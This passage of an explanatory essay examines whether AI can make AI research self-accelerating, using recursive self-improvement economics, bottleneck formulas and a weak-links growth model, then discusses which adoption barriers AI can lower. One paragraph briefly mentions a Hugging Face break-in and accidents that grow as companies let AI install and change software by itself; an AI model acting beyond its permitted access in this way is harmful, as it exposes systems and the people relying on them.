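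Despite all this, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its progress that it can attribute to AI. The two sets of findings are compatible, because researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and people still choose most of the experiments and judge the results. Anthropic expects that if Claude writes code faster than people can read it, human review will become the bottleneck, as it already had at the software company He and colleagues studied.

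### Whether the improvements can sustain themselves

AI can speed up a laboratory's progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI alone could keep accelerating AI progress, with no growth in staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating research would not guarantee it, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

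Their condition is

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a model needs to reach a given ability) divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. To measure ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to it. To keep up the same pace without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to triple what researchers achieve, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point must therefore add about 15 per cent. (With compounding it is closer to 17.)

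The actual gain is probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, each point added about 9 per cent, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the gain per point seems to be rising, because early language models were almost useless to researchers and recent ones help a great deal.

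The conclusion depends on which estimates are used. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining, and one estimate for the whole training process is tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 per cent per point, below the estimated 9. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute spent on internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. If this means that total research effort is more than tripling each year, the threshold is higher. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

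Other writers expect friction to keep progress closer to a straight line. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as laboratories put more agents on a problem, more of the work is wasted or repeated. Even a real acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve rapidly in work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, than in messier fields. A hospital might then have an AI that programs extremely well and still not know how to reorganise its wards.

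### How one slow step limits the whole

Suppose a company needs 40 weeks to introduce an AI system. Its programmers spend 20 weeks connecting the system to existing software, and its managers then spend 20 weeks on security reviews, contracts and staff training. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 22 weeks. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes 20, so it goes only twice as fast. The general formula is

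overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

where f is the share of the time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Even with no limit on s, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f). That is 2 when f is half, 10 when f is 90 per cent and 100 when f is 99 per cent. Once the programming is fast, a better programming model is worth almost nothing to this company, but anything that shortens the contracts or the training is worth a lot.

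Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They treat production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest links. In simplified form, their formula is

Y = (the sum over all tasks of Yi^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

where Y is total output, Yi is the output of one task, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is well below 1, so every task is essential. An unlimited supply of legal research would not make up for having no judges.

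How much total output could grow depends heavily on σ. The table shows the possible growth if half of a set of equally important tasks improved without limit and the other half stayed the same.

| σ | Greatest possible increase in total output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The first row uses Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software development. If all the workers from the automated half moved to the other tasks, every ceiling in the table would double. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists disagree about growth largely because economists take weak links so seriously.

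Past experience partly supports the economists. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came after tasks were first automated, because machines kept improving faster than people did. A company may therefore gain little when AI first becomes slightly cheaper than its staff, and much more as the AI improves.

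They simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes once the last weak links are gone, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Incomes cannot actually be infinite, so this is a sign that the model has stopped applying. The paper is preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

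One gap in the weak-links argument is that weak links need not stay weak. AI could learn to draft the contracts and run the training too, and companies have the strongest reason to automate the steps that delay them. The argument is therefore most convincing for steps that are slow for reasons other than a shortage of skilled work, such as when a law requires a person's signature or a patient takes months to recover.

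### Which barriers AI can lower

AI can directly lower the programming and analysis costs of development. If it cut the engineering cost of the bakery's vision system by 90%, the five-year cost would fall from about $2.9 million to $290,000. Many larger firms could then afford the system, but it would still cost more than four times what the bakery could save. AI does less to lower the cost of chips, electricity and factories. It also cannot speed up tests that have to happen in the real world, such as a clinical trial that follows patients for five years.

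AI can lower the cost of each task more directly than it can lower the other barriers. Better algorithms have already helped to reduce prices, and AI now helps to find such algorithms. It can also do some of the checking, which often costs more than the model. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the Claude website. That is useful, but too few for a company to rely on the tool alone.

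AI can do some of the work of reorganisation, such as moving data and rewriting old software, but managers and staff still have to agree on who does what and who is responsible for mistakes. AI may spread more through new firms, which can build their work around it from the start and take customers from older rivals, as the self-adoption argument predicts. How fast that happens depends on how easily customers can switch, and people rarely switch hospitals or tax offices.

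AI can lower legal barriers only indirectly. It can draft an application to the FDA or collect the documents that the EU's AI Act requires, but officials still have to decide, and applications that are cheaper to prepare may lengthen the queue. Governments can also block access to a system that already works. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that at one point nobody could use the model that had rewritten Bun, because the US government had imposed export controls.

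Public acceptance also depends on other people's decisions. AI's usefulness may attract users without persuading local voters to accept data centres. Accidents like the Hugging Face break-in could make both legal approval and public acceptance harder to get, and they are likely to happen more often the more freely companies let AI install and change software by itself. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the harm, because someone who breaks a single link can stop the whole chain.

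Outside resistance can also slow progress in the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues note that even minor obstacles to selling models would reduce the revenue that pays for more computing power. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly points out that laboratories need their systems to be permitted, adopted and integrated across the economy. A laboratory can automate much of its own research without outside permission, but it still depends on customers, regulators and the neighbours of its data centres to keep that research going.
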